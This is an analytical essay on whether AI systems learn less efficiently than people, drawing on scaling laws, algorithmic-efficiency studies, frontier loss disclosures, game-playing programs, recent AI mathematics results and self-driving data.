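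A model can sometimes gain a skill without changing its parameters. Zhao, Fountas and Wang (2026), in *Can Large Language Model Agents Learn by Watching Tutorial Videos?*, had AI agents study 72 chess videos covering 12 openings. The system wrote questions about each video, kept the ones the model got wrong, and used them to improve a written textbook. The model could then look up the relevant chapters during a game. In 69 percent of games, the model with the textbook came out of the opening in a better position than the same model without it. A human student might also watch six videos per opening, but the researchers didn't test human students, and a better opening is only a small part of playing chess well.

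### Learning from examples in a prompt

Models learn fastest in context. A frontier model can often use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its manual once. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) compared how people and models learn in context using a task called the number game. A player sees one to four numbers that fit a hidden concept, then judges which other numbers from 1 to 100 also fit. After seeing 10, for example, a player might accept 20 and 30 because they are multiples of ten, or 9 and 11 because they are close to 10.

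The researchers gave 255 sets of examples to o1-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, and compared its answers with existing human data. They also compared both with a Bayesian model that combines many possible concepts. After seeing a single number, people generalized to others, while o1-mini mostly accepted only the number it had seen. With more examples, o1-mini's answers came closer to the Bayesian model's, and with four examples they matched about as well as people's did.

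The Bayesian model suggests a reason. If a concept contains m numbers and examples are drawn from it at random, the chance of any particular n examples is (1/m)^n. If the first example is 10, the concept "only 10" has a likelihood of 1, "multiples of ten" has 1/10 and "even numbers" has 1/50. A learner that picks the concept with the highest likelihood will choose "only 10". People seem to believe from the start that such a narrow concept is improbable, so they consider broader ones. Further examples with other numbers rule out "only 10" anyway, which is why the difference shrinks.

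On this evidence, people needed one example and o1-mini needed about four. But the number game has no right answer after one example, so the study measures how closely a model resembles people more than how well it learns. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and a small Llama model did worse than o1-mini, and all four models are now old. The LessWrong essay cites better results on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with only a few examples each, as a sign that newer models need fewer examples. A commenter replied that ARC-AGI also favors people, because the puzzles suit human vision.

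### A range for each kind of learning

These comparisons support very different ranges:

| Kind of learning | Data AI needs, as a multiple of a person's | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Language from scratch, counting only words | 10 to 150,000 | How much text adult-level ability really requires |
| Games from scratch | Under 1 to over 1,000 | How much prior knowledge the game rewards |
| One more skill, by retraining | 50 to a few thousand | How much of the data companies buy is necessary |
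| A simple pattern, from examples in a prompt | 1 to 10 | Whether the result extends to harder tasks |

The low end of the range for language is based on the 2.5 billion tokens that models needed before they could learn in context. The high end is 40 trillion tokens divided by an adult's 200 million words. The true gap for an adult's command of language must be well below the high end, but nobody has trained a model to match an adult and nothing more, so its size is unknown. The range for retraining compares a student's one or two attempts at each problem with the hundreds to thousands that Patel says a model makes.

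The range for games probably holds for AlphaStar too. The LessWrong essay calculates from the published training details that the whole group of programs played for about 13,300 years, which is about 580 times the 23 years of human practice. Bouchard's figure of 60,000 years gave a gap of over 2,500-fold against the same 23 years.

The essay attributes the language gap to prior knowledge, sensory data, the brain's size, the lack of world models and training methods that waste data. It doesn't say how much each contributes, but some of the contributions can be estimated. If a brain has 15 times as many adjustable connections as a frontier model, the scaling law implies that this cuts the data needed by a factor of four. Rereading text can cut it by another factor of four, and practice on artificial patterns by about 1.5. Even if these effects multiply fully, they cut the data needed by a factor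 of 24, which would reduce a 150,000-fold gap to about 6,000-fold. Prior knowledge, the senses and world models would have to explain the rest, and nobody has measured how much they reduce the data needed to learn language. The essay therefore hasn't shown that the known ingredients are enough to explain the gap, though it may be right that no major one is missing.

The argument that AI can't cope with a changing world depends on how fast a trained system adapts. In the earlier example, a person adjusted to an opponent's new tactic in 10 games and AI needed 25,000. Based on the ranges above, a system that had to retrain would need 500 to a few tens of thousands of games, and the opponent might well have changed tactics again by then. A system that could learn the tactic from examples in its prompt would need 10 to 100 games.

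## Whether the gaps are closing

These ratios describe AI at particular moments, and many are changing. Different kinds of efficiency improve at different rates, and developers sometimes trade one for another.

### What researchers measure

To measure compute efficiency, researchers choose a target, such as a test score or a loss, and count the arithmetic operations that successive methods need to reach it. To measure sample efficiency, they count tokens or examples instead. Engineers state a chip's energy efficiency in operations per joule, which is its speed divided by its power draw. The price of a task depends on all three, as well as on chip prices, competition and how fully companies use their machines.

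A company can make a model cheaper to run by making it smaller and training it on more data. The model in the earlier example had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. According to the scaling law, a model half that size can reach the same loss if it trains on 2.6 times as many tokens. Training takes 1.3 times as many operations, but each answer takes half as many, which is worthwhile for a company whose model answers billions of questions. Patel and Han report that frontier models train on up to 100 times as much data for their size as would make the best use of a training budget. Part of the growth in training collections is therefore a choice about running costs, not a sign that AI is becoming a worse learner.

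### Computation for a fixed result

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), an influential early study, measured how much computation later networks needed to recognize photographs as well as AlexNet, the network that set off the boom in neural networks in 2012. By 2019, a network called EfficientNet-b0 needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, so compute efficiency had doubled about every 16 months. Moore's law, the long-running trend in computer chips, would have given an 11-fold improvement over the same seven years.

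Hernandez and Brown divided the gain into fewer passes through the training photographs and fewer operations per pass:

| Network | Passes needed, compared with AlexNet | Operations per pass | Total operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 11 times fewer | 2.6 times more | 4.3 times fewer |
| MobileNet v1 | 8.2 times fewer | 1.35 times fewer | 11 times fewer |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 3.8 times fewer | 5.5 times fewer | 21 times fewer |
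| EfficientNet-b0 | 22 times fewer | 2 times fewer | 44 times fewer |

ShuffleNet needed only a fifth of GoogLeNet's operations, but nearly three times as many passes through the training photographs. Compute efficiency improved, but the network learned less each time it processed a photograph. Every network trained on the same collection, so those that needed fewer passes did not use fewer photographs.

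The measured improvement depends on how long AlexNet was trained. AlexNet had reached 99.6 percent of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If its developers had stopped there, the improvement would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold.

The best-known estimate for language models is much higher. In 2024 Ho and colleagues analyzed hundreds of past models and concluded that better methods had made training 22,000 times more compute-efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5 times a year. Whitfill argued in 2025 that this estimate was perhaps ten times too high, because models that used better methods also tended to use more computation, making the effects of the two hard to separate. A 2,200-fold gain would still mean efficiency doubled every year.

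### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small modern transformer, replaced one improvement at a time with its older equivalent, and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements saved less than a factor of two. The separate savings multiply to 21.7-fold, but the improvements together gave only 7.9-fold because some of their effects overlapped. The improvements therefore accounted for only a small part of the 22,000-fold gain at small scale.

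Gundlach and colleagues found much of it by comparing transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to the largest runs of 2017 gives an advantage of about 77 times.

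An advantage grows in this way when two designs have different exponents in their scaling laws. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove falls in proportion to C^−a for the old design and C^−b for the new one, where C is the computation used and b is larger than a. The new design can then match the old one with C/f(C) operations, where

f(C) is proportional to C^(1 − a/b)

If a/b is 0.75, using 10,000 times as much training compute makes the new design's advantage ten times larger, even without any new invention. The compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, the advantage would grow by 42 percent a year. Someone comparing each year's models with an LSTM would count that growth as progress in algorithms, while someone comparing them with the first transformer would find no progress.

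For the computation available in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold over an LSTM. Switching to transformers accounts for 352-fold, choosing a better balance between model size and data for another 3.7-fold, and everything else they counted for only 2.6-fold. The estimate is a long extrapolation, because their largest model had 29 million parameters. They also don't know how developers actually balanced size and data in those years. Ho and colleagues' estimate of 22,000-fold is 6.5 times as large.

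Patel and Han's results also suggest that better model designs give only modest gains at small scale. They measured ability directly, with ten fairly easy tests, because loss isn't comparable between models trained on different text. They found a 3.7-fold gain from better recipes between 2019 and 2025, or about 24 percent a year. They think newer designs are valuable mainly because they make very large training runs possible, since older ones become unstable or run out of memory. Better text gave a larger gain, 12-fold, but they suspect it would shrink in bigger models, which have enough capacity to learn from poor text without losing much.

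| What improved | Period | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation to match AlexNet | 2012–2019 | 44-fold | 1.7-fold |
| Computation to match a language model (Ho and colleagues) | 2012–2023 | 22,000-fold | 2.5-fold |
| The same, with Whitfill's correction | 2012–2023 | about 2,200-fold | 2-fold |
| Small language models, better recipes only | 2019–2025 | 3.7-fold | 1.24-fold |
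| Small language models, better text only | 2019–2025 | 12-fold | 1.5-fold |

If efficiency gains depend on scale, they may slow down when computation stops growing. In the earlier example, resources stopped growing after two years but efficiency kept improving 3-fold a year, and the thousandfold gap was offset after about 3.8 years. In the transition Gundlach and colleagues studied, 88 percent of the gain, measured in logarithms, came from the two changes whose value grew with scale. Suppose, as an extreme case, that 88 percent of later efficiency gains also stopped when the resources did. Efficiency would then improve by only 14 percent a year, and the gap would be offset after nearly 17 years instead of 3.8. That is probably too pessimistic, because a new design can be better at every scale, but a limit on electricity or chips could still delay AI by more than the simple formula suggests.

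The opposite problem arises when one number describes all progress in methods. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses "effective compute", which multiplies the amount of computation used by the gain in efficiency. The paper warns that methods may improve faster at reproducing existing abilities with less computation than at producing new ones. Needing 22,000 times less computation to match the best language model of 2012 doesn't show that developers could build a model that performs as if it were 22,000 times larger.

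Progress toward a fixed result can also be uneven. In the NanoGPT speedrun, programmers compete to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the time fell from 45 minutes in early 2024 to 3 minutes by January 2025. It hardly changed until July, then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds over the next three months. Overall, training became 19 times faster on the same hardware. Some of that gain came from rounding numbers more coarsely and organizing the work better on the chips, rather than from reducing the arithmetic that learning requires.

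Progress in algorithms can be surprisingly steady over longer periods. Hernandez and Brown cite commercial programs for mixed-integer programming, a kind of optimization problem. On the same hardware, these programs doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years. The head of a company that sells such programs measured this, so he had a reason to choose favorable problems.

### Data for a fixed result

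A contest that rewards speed excludes methods that learn more from each word but take longer. For years companies also had little use for these methods, because they could easily collect more text. That is changing because the computation for training is growing much faster than the web.

Kim and colleagues asked how well a model could learn from a fixed amount of text if computation were free. They used 200 million tokens, or roughly 150 million words, which is more than a 13-year-old has heard and less than Patel's estimate for an adult. The obvious approach is to use a bigger model and go over the text more often. This helps at first, but eventually the model overfits, which means that it memorizes details of its training text that don't help with anything else, and its loss on unseen text rises. Their solution had four steps:

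1. They discouraged memorizing, which is called regularization. Their method, weight decay, shrinks every parameter slightly at each step of training. A pattern that runs through the whole text keeps pushing the parameters back up, while a quirk of one sentence mostly fades. The best strength was 30 times the usual one.
2. They trained larger and larger models with this stronger weight decay. The models no longer overfitted, and their loss fell along a smooth curve, from which the researchers estimated the loss of an infinitely large model.
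3. They trained several models independently on the same text and combined their predictions. This is called ensembling, and it lowered the estimated limit further.
4. They estimated the loss as both the size and the number of models grew without limit. To match it, the baseline method would need 5.17 times as much data.

Ensembling works because models that start from different random numbers make different mistakes. Suppose one model gives the correct next word a probability of 50 percent and another gives it 10 percent. Their losses are 0.69 and 2.30, an average of 1.50. If they average their probabilities instead, the correct word gets 30 percent and the loss is 1.20. Running many models for every answer would take a lot of computation, but Kim and colleagues trained one model to imitate an ensemble eight times its size, and the single model kept 83 percent of the benefit.

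This partly supports Gwern's suggestion that very large networks could learn more like people do if developers strongly penalized memorizing. The penalty let larger models keep improving, but only toward a limit still far from human efficiency.

Q Labs's *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) shows a larger reduction in training data. The project fixes the training text at 100 million tokens and allows any amount of computation. In March 2026, within a few weeks of starting, Q Labs matched the performance that an ordinary language model gets from a billion tokens. It used an ensemble of 1.8-billion-parameter models, with 18 billion parameters in total.

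In both results, the model did about as well as one trained in the ordinary way on a billion tokens. Llama 4 Scout trained on 40 trillion, about 40,000 times as many. Llama's training covers things an adult doesn't know, so the fair target is lower, but a tenfold reduction in training data would still only shrink the gap in word counts from 150,000-fold to 15,000-fold. Closing the rest would take about four more tenfold reductions. Regularization and ensembling are old ideas, and the next tenfold reduction may be harder to find.

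Kim and colleagues' fitted curves predict that their saving will hold for larger amounts of text, but nobody could use the Slowrun method unchanged on the amount of text used to train a frontier model. The method uses 180 parameters per training token, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter model used one parameter per 20 tokens. With 40 trillion tokens, the Slowrun ratio would require 7.2 quadrillion parameters, and a single pass over the text would take about 17,000 times as many operations as a recent training run. A company would have to use a much smaller ensemble and accept a smaller saving.

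At the scale of a human upbringing, though, computation is no obstacle. At the same ratio, one pass over 200 million tokens takes about 4×10^19 operations, so a frontier compute budget of 10^26 operations would allow more than two million passes. Learning from so few words would still require a method that keeps improving as computation grows, and in Kim and colleagues' experiments the improvement levels off.

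Their most encouraging result came from further training an already trained model on mathematical text, where their methods needed 17.5 times less data than the usual approach. This is closer to Patel's main complaint, which is about new skills. If the same saving applied to skills in general, the gap of 50-fold to a few thousandfold estimated above would become roughly 3-fold to a few hundredfold. But learning a job by trial and error is different from reading mathematics, and nobody has shown that ensembling helps as much with it.

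### Falling loss at the frontier

All of these experiments used small models. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published the first long record of a frontier company's progress in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki argues that companies should compare models by log-perplexity, another name for pretraining loss, and use it to agree on safety limits. OpenAI measured the loss on some of its own code that it had kept out of training.

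Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyzed the record of 13 models for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If computation and data rise steadily, loss should fall more and more slowly, because in the scaling law each halving of the data penalty takes about 6.6 times as much data and removes less loss than the one before. So either OpenAI's inputs began to grow faster or its methods improved.

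The acceleration may be less sudden than it looks. LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, so when it succeeded in early 2026, two years of ordinary research and unused computing capacity took effect at once. Averaged over the delay, loss fell by 0.057 a year, from 0.904 at the release of GPT-4o in May 2024 to 0.761 at the release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. That is about two and a half times the earlier rate, rather than seven times.

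The measurement has weaknesses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for this. If a new system divides the same text into 8 percent fewer tokens, the loss per token rises by almost 9 percent even if the model predicts the text equally well. At a loss of 0.9, the increase is about 0.08, as much as the whole improvement OpenAI recorded in the first three years. An uncorrected change in 2024 would hide earlier progress, but it wouldn't explain the fall in 2026. Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the graph came from how OpenAI measured loss. Mowshowitz doubts this, though he notes that OpenAI says the sample of code is small.

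*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on December 4, shows a similar but milder change in the losses of Anthropic's models. A Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), lists the values. Loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. It fell from 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026 to 0.225 for an unreleased model in November, or about 0.043 a year. Anthropic and OpenAI test their models on different text, so their losses can't be compared.

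### Why lower loss need not mean better learning

Loss falls when a developer uses more computation, more data or a better method, and a curve of loss over time doesn't show which of these happened. The scaling law makes this easy to see. The 70-billion-parameter model from earlier has a loss of 1.97. Any of these changes would lower it to 1.94:

| Change | Training tokens | Training operations | Data the method needs to remove a given amount of loss |
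|---|---|---|---|
| A larger model and more data | 1.8 times as many | 3.3 times as many | The same |
| More data only | 4 times as much | 4 times as many | The same |
| A method with a 40 percent smaller B | The same | The same | A quarter as much |

Only the last change improves sample efficiency. Even a smaller B doesn't always mean a better learner, because cleaner or more relevant text can also lower B. OpenAI's test is made of computer code, so adding good code to the training text would probably lower the loss on that test even if the model were no better at learning. Similarly, students learn faster from a better textbook, but this doesn't show that their brains have improved.

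According to 机器之心, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far less. Kaplan thinks a company could stay at the frontier without exceeding that amount in a single run. McCandlish's figures are stronger evidence of compute efficiency at large scale than any extrapolation from small models. But they don't include how much data the models used, and Kaplan says companies still need vast amounts of computation for experiments, reinforcement learning and producing synthetic data. A company that uses computation to write better training text can make its final run smaller without creating a more sample-efficient learner.

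Loss also leaves out what a model learns after pretraining. Anthropic scores models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability:

| Model | Pretraining loss (each company's own text) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
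| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text about equally well, but o3 scored 22 points higher. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). o3 also scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss, meaning that it predicts text better. So a stall in pretraining doesn't mean that ability has stalled. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although its models became much more capable.

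### Patel's doubt

The evidence on pretraining through the end of 2025 is mostly consistent with Patel's doubt that AI has become much more sample-efficient. Better text contributed more than better training recipes, at least in small models, and OpenAI's pretraining loss changed little.

The evidence since then is harder to interpret. Methods that need five to ten times less data now exist for small models, and the loss of frontier models is falling quickly. But companies haven't said whether they use these methods, and the loss curves would look the same if they had bought more text. To settle the question, a company would have to publish, along with each loss, how many parameters the model had, how many different tokens it trained on and how many passes it made over them. Anyone could then estimate whether the data penalty had shrunk for the same amount of text. Training old and new methods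 on one fixed collection would be better, since it would separate the effect of the method from the effect of text quality.

None of this would test the other half of Patel's claim, which is about how many attempts a model needs to learn a new skill. No company publishes that number over time. The nearest public evidence is in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which looked for changes in the pace of progress on four measures. Progress on three of them, which mostly cover mathematics and programming, sped up when companies introduced reasoning models. Those models improved two to three times as fast as other models. Progress on the fourth measure, WeirdML, did not speed up. WeirdML allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies haven't focused their training on that kind of task.

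This is what one would expect if reinforcement learning had made models better at the skills they practice without making them learn much faster from a few tries. Epoch AI cautions that it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change. The models have also improved on WeirdML, but at a steady rate.

### Price and hardware

Prices can fall much faster than the amount of learning or arithmetic a task requires. In a contest called DAWNBench, the cost of training a network to recognize photographs at a set accuracy fell 184-fold in less than a year, from $2,323 to $12.60. Hernandez and Brown found only a tenfold reduction in the operations needed to reach that accuracy. The rest came from cheaper cloud computing, better chips and programs that used the chips more fully. At an assumed $2 an hour for each chip, the cost of the speedrun's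 training would also have fallen, from $12 for the 45-minute version to about 62 cents for the 140-second version on the same hardware.

Chips improve more steadily. Epoch AI estimates that AI hardware becomes 40 percent more energy efficient each year. Hernandez and Brown used almost the same rate for Moore's law, 11-fold in seven years, or 41 percent a year. The longer-term average is not far below that, since power per component has fallen 10^8-fold in the about seventy years since von Neumann's vacuum tubes, an average efficiency gain of 30 percent a year.

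How soon this would close the gap in operations per joule depends on how much computing a brain does. The RTX 4090 gaming card performs about 1.8×10^11 operations per joule. The table shows how long chips would take to catch up from that starting point at 40 percent a year, using Carlsmith's range of estimates for a 20-watt brain:

| Brain's operations per second | Brain's operations per joule | Advantage over the card | Years to close it |
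|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 5×10^11 | 2.7-fold | 3 |
| 10^14 | 5×10^12 | 27-fold | 10 |
| 10^15 | 5×10^13 | 270-fold | 17 |
| 10^17 | 5×10^15 | 27,000-fold | 30 |

Specialized AI chips do more operations per joule than a gaming card, partly because they calculate with less precise numbers, so their efficiency is closer to the brain's. That comparison uses top speeds, though, and a chip that spends much of its time waiting for data from memory is less efficient. Better chips could also help narrow the gap in data, because methods like Kim and colleagues' save data by doing more arithmetic, which better chips can do with less energy.

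## Where less efficient methods overtook people, and where they have not

AI can overtake people without closing an efficiency gap. Several of its most famous victories were won by programs that used thousands or millions of times as much of some resource as a person does. But other programs that are at least as inefficient have made much slower progress at driving cars and controlling robots.

| Case | What the machine used | What a person uses | Result | What made the waste affordable |
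|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, chess, 1997 | 200 million positions a second | About 3 positions a second | Beat the world champion | Special chips and exact rules |
| AlphaGo Zero, Go, 2017 | 4.9 million games in three days | At most about 110,000 games in a lifetime | Far stronger than any person | Simulated games with automatic scoring |
| AlphaZero, chess, 2018 | 44 million games in nine hours | At most about 110,000 games in a lifetime | Beat the leading chess program | Simulated games with automatic scoring |
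| AlphaStar, StarCraft II, 2019 | 971,000 human games, then about 13,300 years of play | At most 23 years of play | Ranked above 99.8 percent of players | Many copies of the game running at once |
| Language models, mathematics, 2026 | About 30 trillion words | At most a few hundred million words | Settled famous open problems | Cheap text, proof checkers and many users |
| Waymo, driving | About 200 million driverless miles, and billions of simulated ones | 600 to 900 miles of practice | Fewer injury crashes than people, in some cities | One trained system for a whole fleet |
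| General-purpose robots | Millions of hours of demonstrations | A few hours to learn to operate a robot arm | Still behind people at open-ended work | Little so far, because robots practice in real time |

The lifetime figure for board games assumes ten games a day for thirty years, and the figure for driving assumes 20 to 30 hours of practice at 30 miles an hour. The developers of the language models that solved open problems haven't published how much training text they used, so that row uses the amount for Llama 4 Scout. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 700,000 years to finish it.

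### Chess and Go

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997, could examine about 200 million chess positions a second. IBM estimated that Kasparov examined three a second. Deep Blue had 480 chips built for chess, and grandmasters helped IBM's engineers improve the formula it used to judge positions. It won largely by "counting out", or searching through possible moves, which Dreyfus had thought would not be enough.

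Later programs showed that most of this searching was unnecessary. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with a grandmaster-level performance. It examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's rate. As with aircraft, engineers first built something wasteful that worked, then made it efficient.

Checking every possible sequence of moves is hopeless in Go, where a player has roughly 250 legal moves each turn. Looking ten moves ahead involves about 10^24 sequences, more than a billion times as many as in chess. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero used a neural network to suggest good moves and evaluate positions, trained only on games the program played against itself. After three days and 4.9 million games, or about 19 a second, it won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

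AlphaZero applied the same method to chess. It practiced for 44 million games and then needed to examine only 60,000 positions a second, a thousandth as many as Stockfish, the leading chess program of the time. In 1,000 games against Stockfish, it won 155 and lost six. AlphaZero practiced far more than a person does, but this was worthwhile because the practice has to happen only once and reduces the searching needed in every game.

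Practice of this kind can leave surprising gaps. In 2023, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program that learns much as AlphaGo Zero did and normally beats any human. Their program won over 97 percent of its games against KataGo, mostly by getting it to misjudge a large ring of its own stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help. KataGo had played millions of games, but such rings rarely arise when strong programs play each other. A person who lost this way once would probably notice and avoid it.

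### StarCraft II

AlphaStar could not start from random play as AlphaGo Zero did, because random actions in StarCraft II almost never do anything useful. DeepMind first trained it to imitate 971,000 recorded human games. That alone made it better than about 84 percent of ranked players. It then practiced for 44 days in a league of programs, some of which were trained only to find and exploit the others' weaknesses.

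DeepMind added these opponents because a player in ordinary self-play may learn to beat its latest rival and forget how to beat an earlier one. The final version ranked above 99.8 percent of players, but it didn't beat everyone. The league needed about 13,300 years of play to reach that rank. The extra experience had to make up for both slow learning and the lack of human opponents who would have found the system's weaknesses.

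### Two open problems in mathematics

Mathematics is a harder test than a game because a new proof can't simply repeat what people have already written. Two results from late 2026 show what models trained on trillions of words can do in mathematics.

In 3-SAT, a standard problem in computer science, the task is to decide whether any choice of values for n yes-or-no variables satisfies every condition on a list. Each condition involves at most three of the variables. Trying all the possibilities takes up to 2^n steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that even the best method must take exponentially many steps, meaning at least c^n for some fixed c greater than 1. It made precise the belief that some searches can't avoid the combinatorial explosion that worried Lighthill.

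The hypothesis is false. An internal Claude model found an algorithm that takes 2^o(n) steps, so the exponent shrinks as a fraction of n as n grows. The algorithm can also count the solutions. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), the model found its core on October 16 with 14 million output tokens and no human input, and the proof has a formal version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI announced its own refutation on October 26, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

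The model's 14 million tokens are about 11 million words. A person speaking at 200 words a minute would take about 900 hours, or 22 forty-hour weeks, to say that much. A mathematician could plausibly spend that long thinking about a hard problem. The figure leaves out training and any failed attempts on other problems, but it suggests that the enormous gap in training data did not lead to a similar gap in the amount of thinking needed to solve the problem.

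The other result settles the invariant subspace problem. A linear operator is a rule that moves the points of a space while preserving addition and scaling. In a complex space with finitely many dimensions, every operator keeps the points of some line on that line. The problem is whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, the kind of space physicists use in quantum theory, also keeps the points of some smaller closed subspace within that subspace. A closed subspace contains all its limit points.

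On November 14, an internal Claude model found a five-page proof that the answer to the invariant subspace problem is no. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) describes how the model built an operator as the limit of simpler ones, each acting on a larger finite-dimensional space than the last, and then showed that assuming this operator has an invariant subspace leads to a contradiction.

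Claude got part of the idea from a single recent example. On November 5 it read a construction from an OpenAI result about hyperinvariant subspaces. A subspace is hyperinvariant if every operator that commutes with the original operator maps it into itself. OpenAI's construction separated its blocks with projections that commute with the operator, and the range of any such projection is an invariant subspace. Claude instead linked copies of the same block with small perturbations, and had a proof nine days after reading the construction. This is some evidence against Bouchard's view that language models generalize only weakly, though Claude had already read a great deal of other mathematics.

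Human experts had learned the subject from far less text and still got this problem wrong. Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced a proof in 2013 that the answer was yes, but someone found a gap in it within days and they withdrew it. Per Enflo, who had helped settle a more general version of the problem in the 1980s, also published an argument in 2023 that the answer was yes. Learning efficiently helps people reach the frontier of a field, but it doesn't guarantee that they will solve the problems there.

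### Why the waste was affordable

These programs could gain experience quickly and cheaply. A computer can play a game of Go in seconds, and a model can attempt a proof as many times as its developer will pay for. A computer could also check their answers. The rules of Go determine who won, and Lean checks whether each step of a proof follows from earlier ones. In most cases, the developer could spread the cost of training over many uses. Deep Blue is an exception, since IBM built it mainly to win a match and retired it soon after, but the publicity was worth the expense.

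Mathematics meets the first condition less well than Go does. A Go program that plays against itself always has an opponent of the right strength, even as it improves. The rules of mathematics don't provide a steady supply of problems that are just hard enough to learn from, so developers have to collect or invent them. Models also wouldn't have got very far starting from random symbols. They needed to learn from centuries of human mathematics first, much as AlphaStar needed human games.

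A proof checker can settle whether a proof is correct, but someone still has to check that it proves the right statement. Matemáticas y sus fronteras lists small differences between the paper on invariant subspaces and its Lean version, including a factor of two in one estimate. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) ran the proof through three separate checkers and traced the formal statement back to its definitions. The formal statement describes the Hilbert-space problem, not the easier version that mathematicians had already solved.

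A checker also can't judge how useful a theorem is. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, the computer scientist Szeider calculated how large a problem has to be before OpenAI's algorithm improves on trying every possibility. The threshold is 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits, while the observable universe has only around 10^80 atoms. The algorithm therefore won't speed up any search on a real computer, but the result matters a great deal to theory because many proofs that other problems are hard assumed the hypothesis. OpenAI calls its manuscripts a form of raw research data, and asked outside experts to organize groups to make sense of them.

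Mathematics has an advantage over games because a single success is enough. If a model proves a theorem once in every 1,000 attempts, 3,000 attempts give it a 95 percent chance of a proof, and a proof checker rejects the failed attempts. Everyone can then use the theorem forever. A Go program that found the winning move once in 1,000 tries would lose every game unless it could also recognize the move, and a self-driving car that mishandled one junction in 1,000 would not be allowed on the road.

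### Driving

Self-driving cars are an example of a less efficient method being used where failures can do serious harm. *The data black hole at the center of AI* says that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, and that Waymo and Tesla have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data, even counting the teenager's 16 years of earlier experience. Waymo, a sister company of Google, said in February 2026 that its driverless taxis had driven nearly 200 million miles with nobody at the wheel.

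The apparent size of the gap depends on which miles and which human hours one counts. Driving 200 million miles at 30 miles an hour takes 6.7 million hours, more than 200,000 times as long as a teenager's driving lessons. The ratio falls to about 70 if all of the roughly 93,000 hours a 16-year-old has been awake count as preparation. By early 2026, Tesla's customers had driven over 7 billion miles with its driver-assistance software. At the same speed, that is about 2,500 times a teenager's waking hours, which is within Patel's range. But none of these totals measures how much experience the systems needed, because companies train on selected recordings, drive many miles after a system is already good, and add billions of miles of simulation.

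Waymo's system is now safer than human drivers by most measures on the roads it serves. Over 127 million miles through September 2025, the company reports about 90 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and about 80 percent fewer causing any injury. These are still too few miles to conclude much about deaths. American drivers are involved in roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so even human drivers would probably have been involved in only one or two over that distance.

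The cars lack a teenager's ability to cope with unfamiliar places and situations. Waymo has expanded city by city, and remote staff help when a car meets a situation it can't handle. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after cars in Austin, Texas, repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children off. A new driver who had been told the rule once would usually follow it. That same month, a power cut turned off traffic lights in San Francisco, and many of Waymo's cars stopped in the street while they waited for staff to confirm what to do.

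Byrnes's critics put much of the blame on the size of the computer in the car. One estimated a 60 percent chance that a much larger game-playing program could learn to drive as well as a person after about two years of varied driving, but the program would need more than 1,000 times the memory of Tesla's current onboard hardware.
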